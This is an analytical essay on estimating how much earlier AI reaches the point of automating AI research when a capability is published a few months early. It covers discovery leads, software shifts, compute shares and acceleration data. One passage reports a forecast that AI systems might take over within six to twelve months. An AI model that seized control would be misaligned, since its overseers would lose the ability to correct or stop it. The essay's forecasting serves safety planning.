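# Estimating the effect of an AI capability arriving a few months early

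## What is being estimated and why a few months can matter

When someone develops or publishes an AI capability earlier than it would otherwise have appeared, later and more powerful AI may arrive earlier too. Estimating that effect means comparing two histories, one with the early arrival and one without it, and asking how many months apart they reach the same level of AI. The difference may be close to the full head start, only a few days, or too small to detect. People who work on AI safety care about it because they want the most powerful systems to come after the research and institutions that could keep them under control, and because some of their own work makes AI more capable.

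A safety team might find a new training method that makes models more reliable on long tasks, so people can check and trust their work more easily. The same models would also be better research assistants, so AI companies would use the method to speed up their own research. If the team publishes now, other safety researchers can build on the method at once, and so can every company trying to build more capable systems. If the team doesn't publish, another group will probably find the method before long. The quantity to estimate is how much publishing now would change the date when much more capable AI arrives.

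Funders face the same question when a grant would pay for work with both kinds of use, and laboratories face it with every release. Builders of protective tools, by contrast, want their tools to arrive early. Software that finds and repairs security holes is most valuable if it exists before the AI that could exploit them, so its builders want to know how many months sooner extra effort would get it ready, and whether the same effort would also speed up the arrival of that AI.

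Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to decide a case of this kind in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had spent about eleven weeks working with the company's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research there. Anthropic had the right to redact the results. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he wrote, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others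 a roadmap for going faster. He also called the material commercially sensitive, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was about safety. He didn't estimate how many months the details would have saved a competitor, and without that estimate one can't judge whether withholding them justified the loss of outside scrutiny.

### Computing power, algorithms and a threshold

AI systems improve mainly because developers train them with more computing power ("compute") and researchers find better algorithms, which here include model designs, training methods and anything else that gets more out of the same chips. *Effective compute* is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer with ten times the chips and algorithms four times as efficient has forty times the effective compute.

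*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress increases compute efficiency about fourfold a year, using Meta's LLaMA 2 models as the reference. At that rate, a result that takes 1,000 chips this year would take 250 next year. The fourfold figure is uncertain, because the 95% interval is 3 to 6 with one estimation method and 1 to 10 with the other, and a gain of 1 means no progress.

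The share of AI progress that comes from algorithms matters a good deal here, because publishing a training method early improves algorithms but does not add chips to data centres. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) summarises an analysis of hundreds of language models in which algorithms contributed more than four factors of ten over a decade and computing power contributed seven. Algorithms therefore account for a little over a third of the total, counted in factors of ten. The share looks smaller for the most capable models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the training compute of the top models rises nearly 5,000-fold, while the algorithmic gains that all developers share are between 7.5-fold and 11-fold. The same calculation, which is not the paper's own, puts those shared gains at about a fifth of the total. It leaves out any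 gains that individual companies keep to themselves.

The two factors are also hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes only a minor share of past efficiency gains to improvements that work equally well at every scale. Many of the others deliver their full benefit only to developers who keep adding computing power. A method that greatly helps a large laboratory may therefore do little for a small one, and one that seems modest today may become more useful as computing power grows.

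An estimate also needs a *threshold*, the level of AI capability whose date one cares about. A common choice is AI that can automate AI research, because AI might then speed up its own progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, warns against conflating the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research with the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He took METR's findings as strong evidence for the first claim and moderate evidence for the second. The threshold date concerns only the first, but it matters even to someone who doubts the second, because Davidson expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even without runaway acceleration.

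### From a lead to a value

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the work. For the safety team, it is what would have happened if they had withheld the method until somebody else found it. The *lead*, written M, is how many months earlier the capability arrives than it would have in the counterfactual. A team that is the only one with a method today may still have a short lead if three other groups are a few weeks behind.

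A lead in one method does not put the whole of AI software ahead by the same number of months. Researchers elsewhere are improving a great many other things in the meantime, and the new method contributes only part of what they need. So the estimate requires another quantity, the *software shift* (L), meaning the number of months by which AI algorithms and methods as a whole are ahead because of the early capability. The *field shift* is the number of months by which AI reaches the threshold itself earlier. Divide the field shift by the software shift and the result is the *pass-through*, w. If software is two months ahead but everyone must still wait for the same data centres to open, the threshold may move by much less than two months and w is well below one. The whole estimate is then a chain:

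**lead (M) → software shift (L) → field shift (w × L) → value**

Most of the effect can be lost at any arrow, so a large lead can end in a negligible field shift, and an argument about one arrow ("nobody else was close to this") settles little by itself. Unlike the others, the last arrow converts months into outcomes that matter, such as whether safety teams finish research in time, whether laws are in force, and how likely a catastrophe is. Whether an earlier arrival makes these outcomes better or worse is itself open to dispute, because some dangers build up with every month spent in a risky condition, while others come from passing through a development at all, and an earlier arrival affects the two differently.

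The philosopher Toby Ord has formally defined another distinction that applies throughout the chain, between a shift and a speed-up. A *shift* is a one-off change, after which AI reaches every later level a fixed number of months earlier. A *speed-up* changes the rate of progress, so the gap in months keeps growing for as long as the change lasts. A shift is easy to mistake for a speed-up on a graph. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery adds 12% to it today. Every later level now comes two months early, whether it is reached next year or in ten years. The vertical gap between the two curves keeps growing, because 12% of a larger number is a larger amount, but the horizontal gap stays at two months.

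### "It would have happened anyway"

Publishing a method can make a capability arrive earlier, even if another group would have found the method anyway. Many people overlook this difference in timing and conclude that publishing has no effect to estimate.

In 2023, people argued about the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Paul Christiano had worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 for safety reasons. RLHF later went into ChatGPT, and some people in the safety community blamed it for a good part of the investment rush that followed. Christiano replied, among other things, that the technique had not mattered much commercially and that it was increasingly inevitable that others would develop it. A critic objected that his work either had no net effect, because others would have done it anyway, or did harm, because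 they would not have.

Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently matters. He pointed out that, by the critic's logic, scaling up language models would also have no effect on the arrival of advanced AI, because companies would have done it anyway for other reasons. He thought that in most of science and engineering, acting sooner is "the main kind of effect that anything has".

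If someone else would have made the same discovery later, the first discoverer's contribution seems to be the time between the two. That interval limits both the harm and the benefit of publishing, since the safety researchers who gain from the method would also have had it a little later. A team that discounts the harm because someone else was about to publish must therefore discount the benefit too. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his years at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, and he said it would be wrong to dismiss even that small effect as unimportant.

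In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture disputed the "anyway" argument, which holds that others will soon make the same advance. Conjecture argued that few researchers work at the cutting edge, so an idea that seems obvious can go unused for a long time. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique a few years before it became widely known. If that is typical, a developer who assumes others will do something soon may be years ahead of them.

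Conjecture made two further arguments, the second stronger than the first. The first is that early progress is exponential, so a small push now has large consequences later. As the 12% example shows, a push on a plain exponential brings later progress forward by a fixed number of months. Those months may matter a great deal, but the gain in months grows only if the push changes the growth rate. The second argument, that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses their own, is sound. If a hundred teams each bring a threshold forward by three days and none of the gains overlap, it arrives about ten months earlier. This is a reason for each team to include its three days in its estimate, but not to inflate them.

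Christiano and Conjecture both treat the effect of early work as an amount of time. They disagree about how much time, and about how heavy a burden of proof to place on anyone who wants to go ahead.

### How much fits into three months

A few months can matter because AI is changing quickly in late 2026, though people disagree about how quickly.

According to METR figures quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved on a combined index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the new rate, three months bring as much progress as four and a half to eight and a half months used to. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic also finished training three successive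 unreleased models between July and October. At that pace, a method that arrives three months early can be used in one or two models that would otherwise have been trained without it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's warning that the acceleration might extend only to well-specified tasks.

OpenAI has measured AI agents on its own research work, which is closer to the threshold than a benchmark is. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rises from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rises from 13% to 35%. If the increase was steady, both rates rose by nearly ten percentage points every three months. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring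 training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that company data contradict the forecasters. He mainly criticizes the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given reliability. Naam argues that the 80% reliability horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He attributes the difference to benchmark tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real research is messier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving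 rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If Naam is right, the threshold is further away than the benchmarks suggest and each month of lead represents less progress.

Christiano has become much more alarmed since 2023, so his old remarks about a few days are not a good guide to his present view. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. A three-month shift in the field would be a quarter to a half of the time left for someone with that view, but just over 1% for someone who expects the threshold in twenty years.

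### The team's problem

The safety team could publish its full training method today or keep it private until another group publishes something equivalent. Its threshold is AI that can automate AI research, and it wants to know how many months earlier the world would reach that threshold if the team published today.

The team knows how much more its own researchers get done with the method, and it can find out roughly who else is working on the same problem. It knows much less about how quickly the large companies would adopt the method or how much of their progress depends on advances of this sort, and it has no influence over when new chips and data centres come into service. The numbers in this example are illustrative round figures that aren't based on measurements. A real team would have to replace every one, starting with the date on which somebody else would have published.

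## Estimating how much earlier the capability arrives

The safety team's lead depends on when another group would publish the same method, which can only be estimated. A simple approach is to assume that each group that might find the method has a constant chance of doing so per unit of time. *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?* (Lipton, 2011) describes a model of this kind, which Lipton's co-author Ken Regan proposed to explain why two people sometimes prove the same theorem at nearly the same time. Regan wanted the probability of a second proof before news of the first could spread. He didn't calculate the expected lead, but doing so takes only one more step.

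Suppose k groups work independently and each finds the method at a rate of ρ per year. Together they find it at a rate of kρ, and the probability that none of them has found it after t years is e^(−kρt). Adding up that probability over all future time (integrating it from zero to infinity) gives the average wait:

**expected lead: M = 1/(kρ)**

The team knows of four groups working on the same problem and gives each a rate of 0.5 a year, meaning each would need two years on average on its own. The combined rate is 2 a year, so the expected lead is six months. But under the same assumptions, there is an even chance that one of the groups publishes within about four months, and a 14% chance that none has published after a year.

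Other people need time to read about the method and get it working whoever publishes it, so that time cancels out and doesn't belong in M. The time a rival keeps its own discovery secret doesn't cancel, because the rival no longer needs the team's paper but everyone else is still waiting for the method. For a question about the whole field, ρ should therefore be the rate at which a group finds the method and publishes it.

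### Choosing the rate

Counting groups is easier than guessing how fast they work. One source of evidence is the team's own unpublished ideas. Most research groups have some written down, and they can check which ones others have since published. The estimated rate is the number of ideas that others published, divided by the total time all the ideas have waited. If the team shelved eight ideas, other groups have since published six of them, and the waits add up to three years, the estimate is 2 a year, the combined rate assumed above. The total must include the waits for the two ideas that nobody has published, or the estimate will be too high. If the team tended to shelve its duller ideas, the estimate will be too low for its good ones.

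The team also has to decide what counts as finding the method, because a different technique that does the same job would end the lead too. Christiano and his critic disagreed about this in the 2023 argument over RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example dialogues instead. The critic answered that such training was a poor substitute, and that among laboratories focused on capabilities, only Anthropic had built its own RLHF pipeline. If Christiano was right, every group able to collect good dialogues was relevant and the lead was short, whereas the critic's view leaves very few relevant groups.

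### Where a constant chance goes wrong

In Regan's model, a theorem doesn't get easier to prove over time. If news takes a year to spread and prominent problems stay open for roughly 25 years, the model predicts that about one prominent theorem in 25 will have two independent discoverers. Lipton thought the true share was higher in the fields he knew. The mathematician Tim Gowers, commenting on the post, called the assumption of independence obviously wrong. He argued that a problem often becomes tractable because other results have improved the available tools, and then it becomes tractable for several people at once. Another reader gave the example of four groups that submitted announcements of the same new knot invariant within a few days of each other in the autumn of 1984. All four had started from recent work by the mathematician Jones.

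New hardware can have the same effect as new mathematics. Suppose the next generation of chips arrives in nine months, nobody else would think of the method before then, and the other groups would need a month on average after that. Publishing now gives a lead of ten months if the method already works on today's chips, but a usable lead of one month if it needs the new chips too. The constant-rate formula would give neither answer.

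Rivals may also not be independent because they share information. The post *What makes a scientific fact ripe for discovery* points out that groups that do this tend to succeed or fail together. If the team's four rivals are really two pairs, and each pair would find the method together or not at all, then k is 2 and the expected lead doubles to twelve months. But sharing also speeds up discovery. If it doubles each pair's rate, the expected lead is six months again. Reducing k to account for sharing, without also raising the rate, can therefore overstate the lead.

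Then there are ideas that nobody else would find. If the rate is zero, the formula gives an infinite lead, and even a small chance of this dominates the average. The threshold date keeps the answer finite, because a lead is of no further interest once AI has reached the threshold anyway. With the threshold T years away, the expected lead becomes

**M = (1 − e^(−kρT))/(kρ)**

A threshold three years away barely changes the team's expected lead of six months, while one a year away cuts it to about five. If there is also a 10% chance that nobody else is pursuing the capability, the expected lead with the three-year threshold rises from six months to nine. The extra three months come entirely from this unlikely case, so it is better to report the case separately than to include it only in an average.

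These estimates are difficult to check afterwards, because a team that publishes never sees when its rivals would have published if it had kept quiet. Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?* that the people most capable of rediscovering a result are also likely to hear about it and stop looking.

### What the record of discoveries shows

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) draws on a closer examination of 264 such discoveries. Merton thought that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. He also noted that the lists name the people who succeeded and omit everyone who worked on the same problem and failed.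 The lists therefore can't be used to estimate how many researchers it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time. In the notation used here, they contain neither k nor ρ. Merton warned that funders who cut "wasteful duplication" could turn an inevitable discovery into an uncertain one.

Later researchers tried to measure how often scientists independently make the same discovery, and Clancy summarizes their results. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics and the sciences. Although 63% had been scooped at least once in their careers, only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that people were halfway through their projects on average, and so doubles that figure to get about 2.5% per project. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data, since structural biologists deposit nearly every protein model in a shared databank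 before publication. They found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that other scientists habitually cite together and found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million papers. His search could only catch well-cited papers, so it works well for finding examples but gives a poor estimate of the rate.

Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is between 54% and 67%. At 2.5% a year, the formula for M gives an expected lead of about forty years, which makes the team's assumption of six months look far too short.

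But these figures are for average papers, which few people compete to write. Hill and Stein also estimated how many citations each protein structure was likely to earn, using only what scientists knew before they started. The more promising proteins attracted more groups, and the most popular cluster drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median one. As an illustration, Clancy suggests that an important idea might face a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, which leaves a 12% chance that it is still undiscovered after twenty years. Even that rate implies an expected lead of nearly ten years. The team's combined rate is about nineteen times higher, so the team needs evidence from AI itself to defend a lead of six months.

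### How quickly AI laboratories catch up

Reasoning models are the best-known recent case. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and kept the details of the training private. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of a similar model in November, and Google released one in December. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its R1 model and explained how it had trained it. So a competitor had something comparable about two months after o1-preview, and a usable training method was public after about four.

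Those months are short by the standards of Clancy's studies, but they don't directly measure M. Competitors learned from OpenAI's release that the approach worked, which is often the most valuable thing to know about an expensive experiment. Had OpenAI said nothing, they might have taken longer. The count also starts at the release, although OpenAI must have had the method for some time before that. Both points suggest that the true lead was longer than four months. But a competitor may already have been training a similar model in September, in which case OpenAI's lead over that competitor was shorter than the release dates suggest.

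The gap between closed models and open ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, offers a rougher check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put open models' lag behind the best closed models at about a year in late 2024 and, using a different measure, at about three months on average in late 2025. The team's six months falls between the two. But using either number as M would be a mistake, because the lag concerns the performance of whole models, which depends on computing power and data as well as on many separate methods. Developers of open models can also study closed models' outputs and train on them, which they couldn't do with a method that its inventors had never used in public. The comparison also leaves out other closed laboratories, one of which might have had the same method within weeks.

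### Obvious ideas and neglected ones

Clancy concludes that how soon an idea is found depends on whether people can see in advance that it will be important. If they can, many look for it and somebody finds it soon. Ideas whose importance only becomes clear afterwards attract few people, and if one of them gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else tries. The Cold War produced some extreme cases, because Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation from each other. Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the isolation ended, he learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

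Commercial value has the same effect, since companies search hardest where they expect to make money. In March 2025 the research organisation Forethought applied this reasoning to how much sooner extra money and effort could produce AI applications that might reduce catastrophic risks. It thought the gain might be only a few weeks or months for the most obviously profitable or fashionable applications. It thought many months or even years might be possible, though hardly decades, where incentives are weaker, the application is harder to imagine, or there is some other obstacle. These are judgments, not measurements, and they concern what extra effort could achieve, which is slightly different from when a competitor would find the same method. Still, the range is far more plausible for AI than the forty years that the average scientific paper would suggest.

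Conjecture's example of chain-of-thought prompting, which a small circle knew about for years before it spread, is a reason not to assume that everything useful in AI is obvious. But far fewer people were looking then, and every large AI company would want the safety team's method. The expected lead would be three months if the team has overlooked four more groups as fast as the four it knows about, or a year if only two of those four are serious. Six months is a reasonable figure to use in the rest of the estimate, provided the team also runs it with three and twelve months.

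## Deciding whether the advance moves progress once or changes its rate

If the safety team publishes now, everyone gets its method about six months early. The effect on later AI depends on how the method helps. Some methods improve the models people are already building but don't speed up further research. Others speed up research itself, and the field gains that extra speed for those six months, when it would otherwise have lacked the method.

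Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, gives both kinds of change a precise form. His curve v(t) stands for how well humanity is doing at time t, because he wants to know whether reaching the future sooner makes it better. For questions of timing alone, v(t) can stand for the level of AI capability t years from now, and v∗(t) for the level after someone has changed the course of events:

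**shift: v∗(t) = v(t + δt)**

**speed-up: v∗(t) = v(γt)**

Ord calls the shift an "advancement", which moves the whole curve left by a time δt. In the formula, capability jumps at time zero, but Ord expects a real curve to climb to its new position over a period about as long as δt. A speed-up squeezes the curve horizontally by a factor γ. With γ at 1.01, people do in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

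If progress is 5% faster, a capability level due in T years arrives after T/1.05 years, which shortens the wait by one twenty-first. The table compares that with a three-month shift.

| When AI would otherwise have reached the level | Three-month shift | 5% speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 3 months early | 0.6 months early |
| In 3 years | 3 months early | 1.7 months early |
| In 10 years | 3 months early | 5.7 months early |

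The speed-up overtakes the shift after five and a quarter years. The shift is therefore the larger concern for someone who expects the threshold in three years, while the speed-up is the larger concern for someone who expects it in ten, provided the speed-up lasts that long.

The early push that Conjecture warned about moves progress forward once and doesn't change its rate. In Conjecture's graph, a seemingly small push brought dangerous AI much closer. A commenter objected that the push wasn't small, since it was worth a third to a half of all the time remaining. Conjecture replied that it had drawn the graph only to remind people of compounding, and gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20% a year. But if the field was already investing $20 billion and that sum grows at the same rate, the discovery puts investment a little over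 six months ahead, both at the start and ten years later.

### A speed-up that was coming anyway

Ord's doubt about speed-ups is that if one is possible at all, somebody will probably bring it about eventually, so whoever does it first only changes the date. The histories with and without that person's work then both contain the speed-up, at different dates, and the lasting difference between them is a shift. Ord thinks this is probably true of the agricultural revolution, since people took up farming independently in at least five parts of the world. Scholars disagree more about whether the industrial revolution would have happened anyway. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so its inventors may have caused a real speed-up.

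Ord doesn't work out how large the resulting shift is, but the calculation is short. Suppose a method makes software research faster by a fraction s, and others would have found it M months later. Count progress in months of work at the old pace. By the time the others would have found the method, the history that had it from the start has made (1 + s)M months of progress and the other history has made M. From then on both have the method and move at the same pace, so unless something else erodes the difference it stays at

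**software shift: L = sM**

The team assumes that its method makes software research across the whole field 25% faster. For a six-month lead, L is 0.25 × 6, or 1.5 months. A three-month lead gives about three weeks, and a twelve-month lead gives three months.

Gradual adoption doesn't change the result if the method would have spread in the same way after a later discovery. Each group then starts using the method M months sooner than it otherwise would have, however long that group takes to adopt it. Because L is proportional to M, the team can multiply its average lead by s without working through every date on which a rival might have published.

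The 1.5 months are months of work at the old pace. Once everyone has the method, the field does that work in 1.2 months, so later levels of software arrive 1.2 calendar months early. In general, they arrive sM/(1 + s) months early, which is always less than the lead. The team can use the simpler figure of 1.5 because its uncertainty about M matters far more than this correction. If a method doubled the pace, the correction would be too large to ignore, because a six-month lead would be worth six months of work at the old pace but only three calendar months.

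A method that improves models without speeding up research has a smaller lasting effect. Suppose it makes training 12% more efficient and does nothing else, and a rival would have discovered the same gain later. From the day the rival would have published, progress is the same with or without the early discovery, because the same gain can't be applied twice. The gain brings every later level of progress forward permanently only if nobody else would have found it. Otherwise, any lasting effect must come from what people did with the better models in the meantime, such as faster research. The s in the formula should therefore include only the method's effect on the pace of research. Including the whole improvement in model performance will overestimate the shift.

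### Progress around a trend, or progress that accumulates

The formula assumes that work done early stays done and later work builds on it at the usual pace. A researcher at AI Impacts, which studies past technological change for clues about AI, questioned this assumption in a comment on Conjecture's post. The researcher was replying to the claim that faster AI progress now tends to mean slower progress later, and described two simple ways a technology might advance.

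In one model of AI progress, the underlying trend depends only on the date. The quality of the AI that people see at time t is a random draw from a bell curve centred on G₀e^(At), where G₀ is the starting level and A is the growth rate. An unusually good system is a lucky draw, and the next system is drawn from the same trend. The good system may therefore change people's estimate of the trend, but it doesn't bring the threshold any closer. If AI progress works like this, the team's 1.5-month advance will have no lasting effect.

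In the other model, progress doesn't follow a trend. Each day has a small chance of an advance of random size, and the level of the technology is the sum of the advances so far. A large advance makes every later level arrive earlier by the time the field would otherwise have needed to make the same progress, so the team keeps its 1.5 months.

The two cases differ in what follows a large advance. If a trend sets the level, progress looks slow until the trend catches up. If advances accumulate, progress continues at its usual rate. AI Impacts looked for this difference in data on AI and other technologies, and the researcher concluded that a large advance seems to have no effect on the later rate of progress, measured as a percentage. This favours the view that advances accumulate, and so that the shift lasts.

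This evidence is very weak, though. The researcher called the work super preliminary and said that the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and that nobody had done rigorous statistics on it. The researcher also states the result inconsistently in the comment. Just before the conclusion, the researcher writes that the group found no evidence that the size of an advance was independent of the time since the last one, which would fit the opposite conclusion at least as well.

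The researcher's best guess was a third model, in which people draw advances from a limited stock without replacing them. If someone finds an idea today, as with the 12% gain, nobody can find it next year. Early discoveries therefore help for a time, but later progress is a little slower. AI Impacts didn't test this model, because the trends in its data were not slowing down. Most were close to exponential, and a technology running out of ideas might behave quite differently.

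*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a more substantial study from the same organisation, covers 37 technological trends and identifies ten events that each clearly added more to some measure of progress than another century of the earlier trend would have. Growth rates also changed sharply in many of the trends, and these changes tended to accompany the jumps. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large advance leaves the later growth rate unchanged. However, the jumps may not have caused these changes, since a new kind of technology could produce both. Events this large are also a poor guide to the effects of a training method that adds only a few weeks of progress.

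### Testing AI for an acceleration

In a recent example from AI, a jump in progress and a change in its rate came together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress. Two were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon at 50% reliability. The researchers built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

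They fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning constant progress. Another used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, which allowed both a sudden jump and a new slope. A third was a continuous line whose slope could change once. The remaining five bent upwards, ranging from a gentle logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

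Flexible curves tend to fit past data well whether or not they are right, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. They fitted it to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. Their broad conclusions stayed the same across several ways of choosing the data, such as including only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three large laboratories.

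The two separate lines performed best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2. Laboratories had not trained their models for such restricted conditions, which may explain the difference, but the benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easier to use because a computer can check the answers. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

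Several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. This is a serious problem for estimating dates, because curves that agree over six months can be far apart after three years. Two straight lines mean that progress changed pace once and has been steady since, while an exponential means that it keeps getting faster. Ord describes how an exponential could arise from many small speed-ups. If a straight line gets 1% steeper every year, it becomes an exponential, and if each speed-up also makes the next one come sooner, the curve grows to infinity by a finite date.

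The date of the break is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before its break and about 15 afterwards, although the scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the faster time-horizon trend to February or March 2024. If that date is right, reasoning models can't be the whole cause, because OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September and several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend. Searching for a single break may be part of the problem, since a real acceleration can be gradual, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges.

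The same difficulty arose with Anthropic's models in 2026. On the company's version of the ECI, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so the jump was worth about five months of progress. The estimated change in rate depends on where one puts the break in the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's figures for two choices. A break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5 makes the later rate 1.86 times the earlier one, while a break at the next version, Opus 4.6, makes it 4.28 times.

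Later data narrowed the possibilities but left some ambiguity. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and the rate had not changed. The unreleased models in METR's assessment rule that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one, compared with METR's estimate of 1.9 times. Attributing more of the improvement to the jump leaves a smaller change in rate, and there are too few data points to determine the split.

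### What an earlier arrival would have changed

Even with a perfect fit, the safety team couldn't tell whether the advance moved progress once or changed its rate. Ord's shift and speed-up are both differences between two histories, but Epoch compared two periods of the same history. The later period differs from the earlier one in many ways besides the arrival of reasoning models. Within the same few months, laboratories were also letting models use more computing power on each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning.

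Suppose OpenAI had released o1-preview six months earlier, in March 2024, and every other laboratory had followed six months earlier too. If reasoning models caused all of the faster trend, AI would have progressed at two to three times the old pace for six extra months. By the formula sM/(1 + s), every later level would then have come three to four months early. The jump from o1-preview would have added nothing to this after September, because by then it had happened in the actual history too. But if other changes would have produced the faster trend on the same date anyway, later levels would have arrived about when they did. Epoch's data fit both accounts, so the effect that the team is trying to estimate could be three to four months or close to zero.

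Whether the slope changes also depends on the scale used to measure capability. METR's time horizon was close to a straight line before the break only because Epoch took its logarithm. In plain hours, the same steady doubling looks like an acceleration from beginning to end. Saying that AI reaches a given level three months earlier in one history than in another doesn't require choosing a scale, because only the dates matter.

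A comparison between companies comes closest to showing one advance arriving on two dates. In a November 2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the acceleration of 2024 was really an acceleration of OpenAI's models, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's models did not accelerate until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Perhaps both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, Anthropic about a year later.

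If so, by the reasoning behind L = sM, OpenAI's year at double pace should have left it well ahead. It did lead for a time, but Anthropic had been improving slightly faster before either company's change, was again faster after its own, and caught up. However, comparing two competitors is different from comparing two possible histories, because Anthropic could learn from everything OpenAI released. METR attributes most of Anthropic's present acceleration to the company's use of AI in research, but it also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so its explanation and nostalgebraist's could both be partly right.

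## Converting one advance into months for the whole field

The team's method puts software 1.5 months ahead, but reaching the threshold also depends on chips, money and trained people, which a paper doesn't deliver any sooner. For a technical method like the team's, one can estimate the share of AI progress that comes from software and multiply the 1.5 months by it. For a product that mainly attracts money, it is easier to estimate how much investment rises and how much time the increase saves. One can also guess the effect on the whole field directly, which is cruder but can include influences the calculations miss.

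### Software's share of progress

Suppose algorithms become a times as efficient each year and the largest training runs use c times as much compute. Effective compute then grows by a factor of a × c a year, so its logarithm grows by ln a + ln c. Putting software L months ahead adds (L/12) × ln a to that logarithm at once. Dividing this gain by the logarithm's normal monthly growth converts it into months:

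**field shift = L × ln a / (ln a + ln c)**

If the threshold is a fixed level of effective compute, the fraction of a software advance that carries over to the threshold date, w, equals software's share of progress. With algorithms improving threefold a year and compute growing fivefold, w is ln 3/(ln 3 + ln 5) = 1.10/(1.10 + 1.61), or about 0.41. The team's 1.5 months of software progress then bring the threshold forward by about 0.6 months, or eighteen days.

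The growth rate of compute is fairly well established. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts it at fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure. This rate may not last. Epoch AI also found that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and expects longer runs to stop making economic sense around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. At 3.6-fold growth, software's share of progress would rise to 0.46, because the rest of progress would be slower, and the team's 1.5 months would convert to 0.7 months for the whole field.

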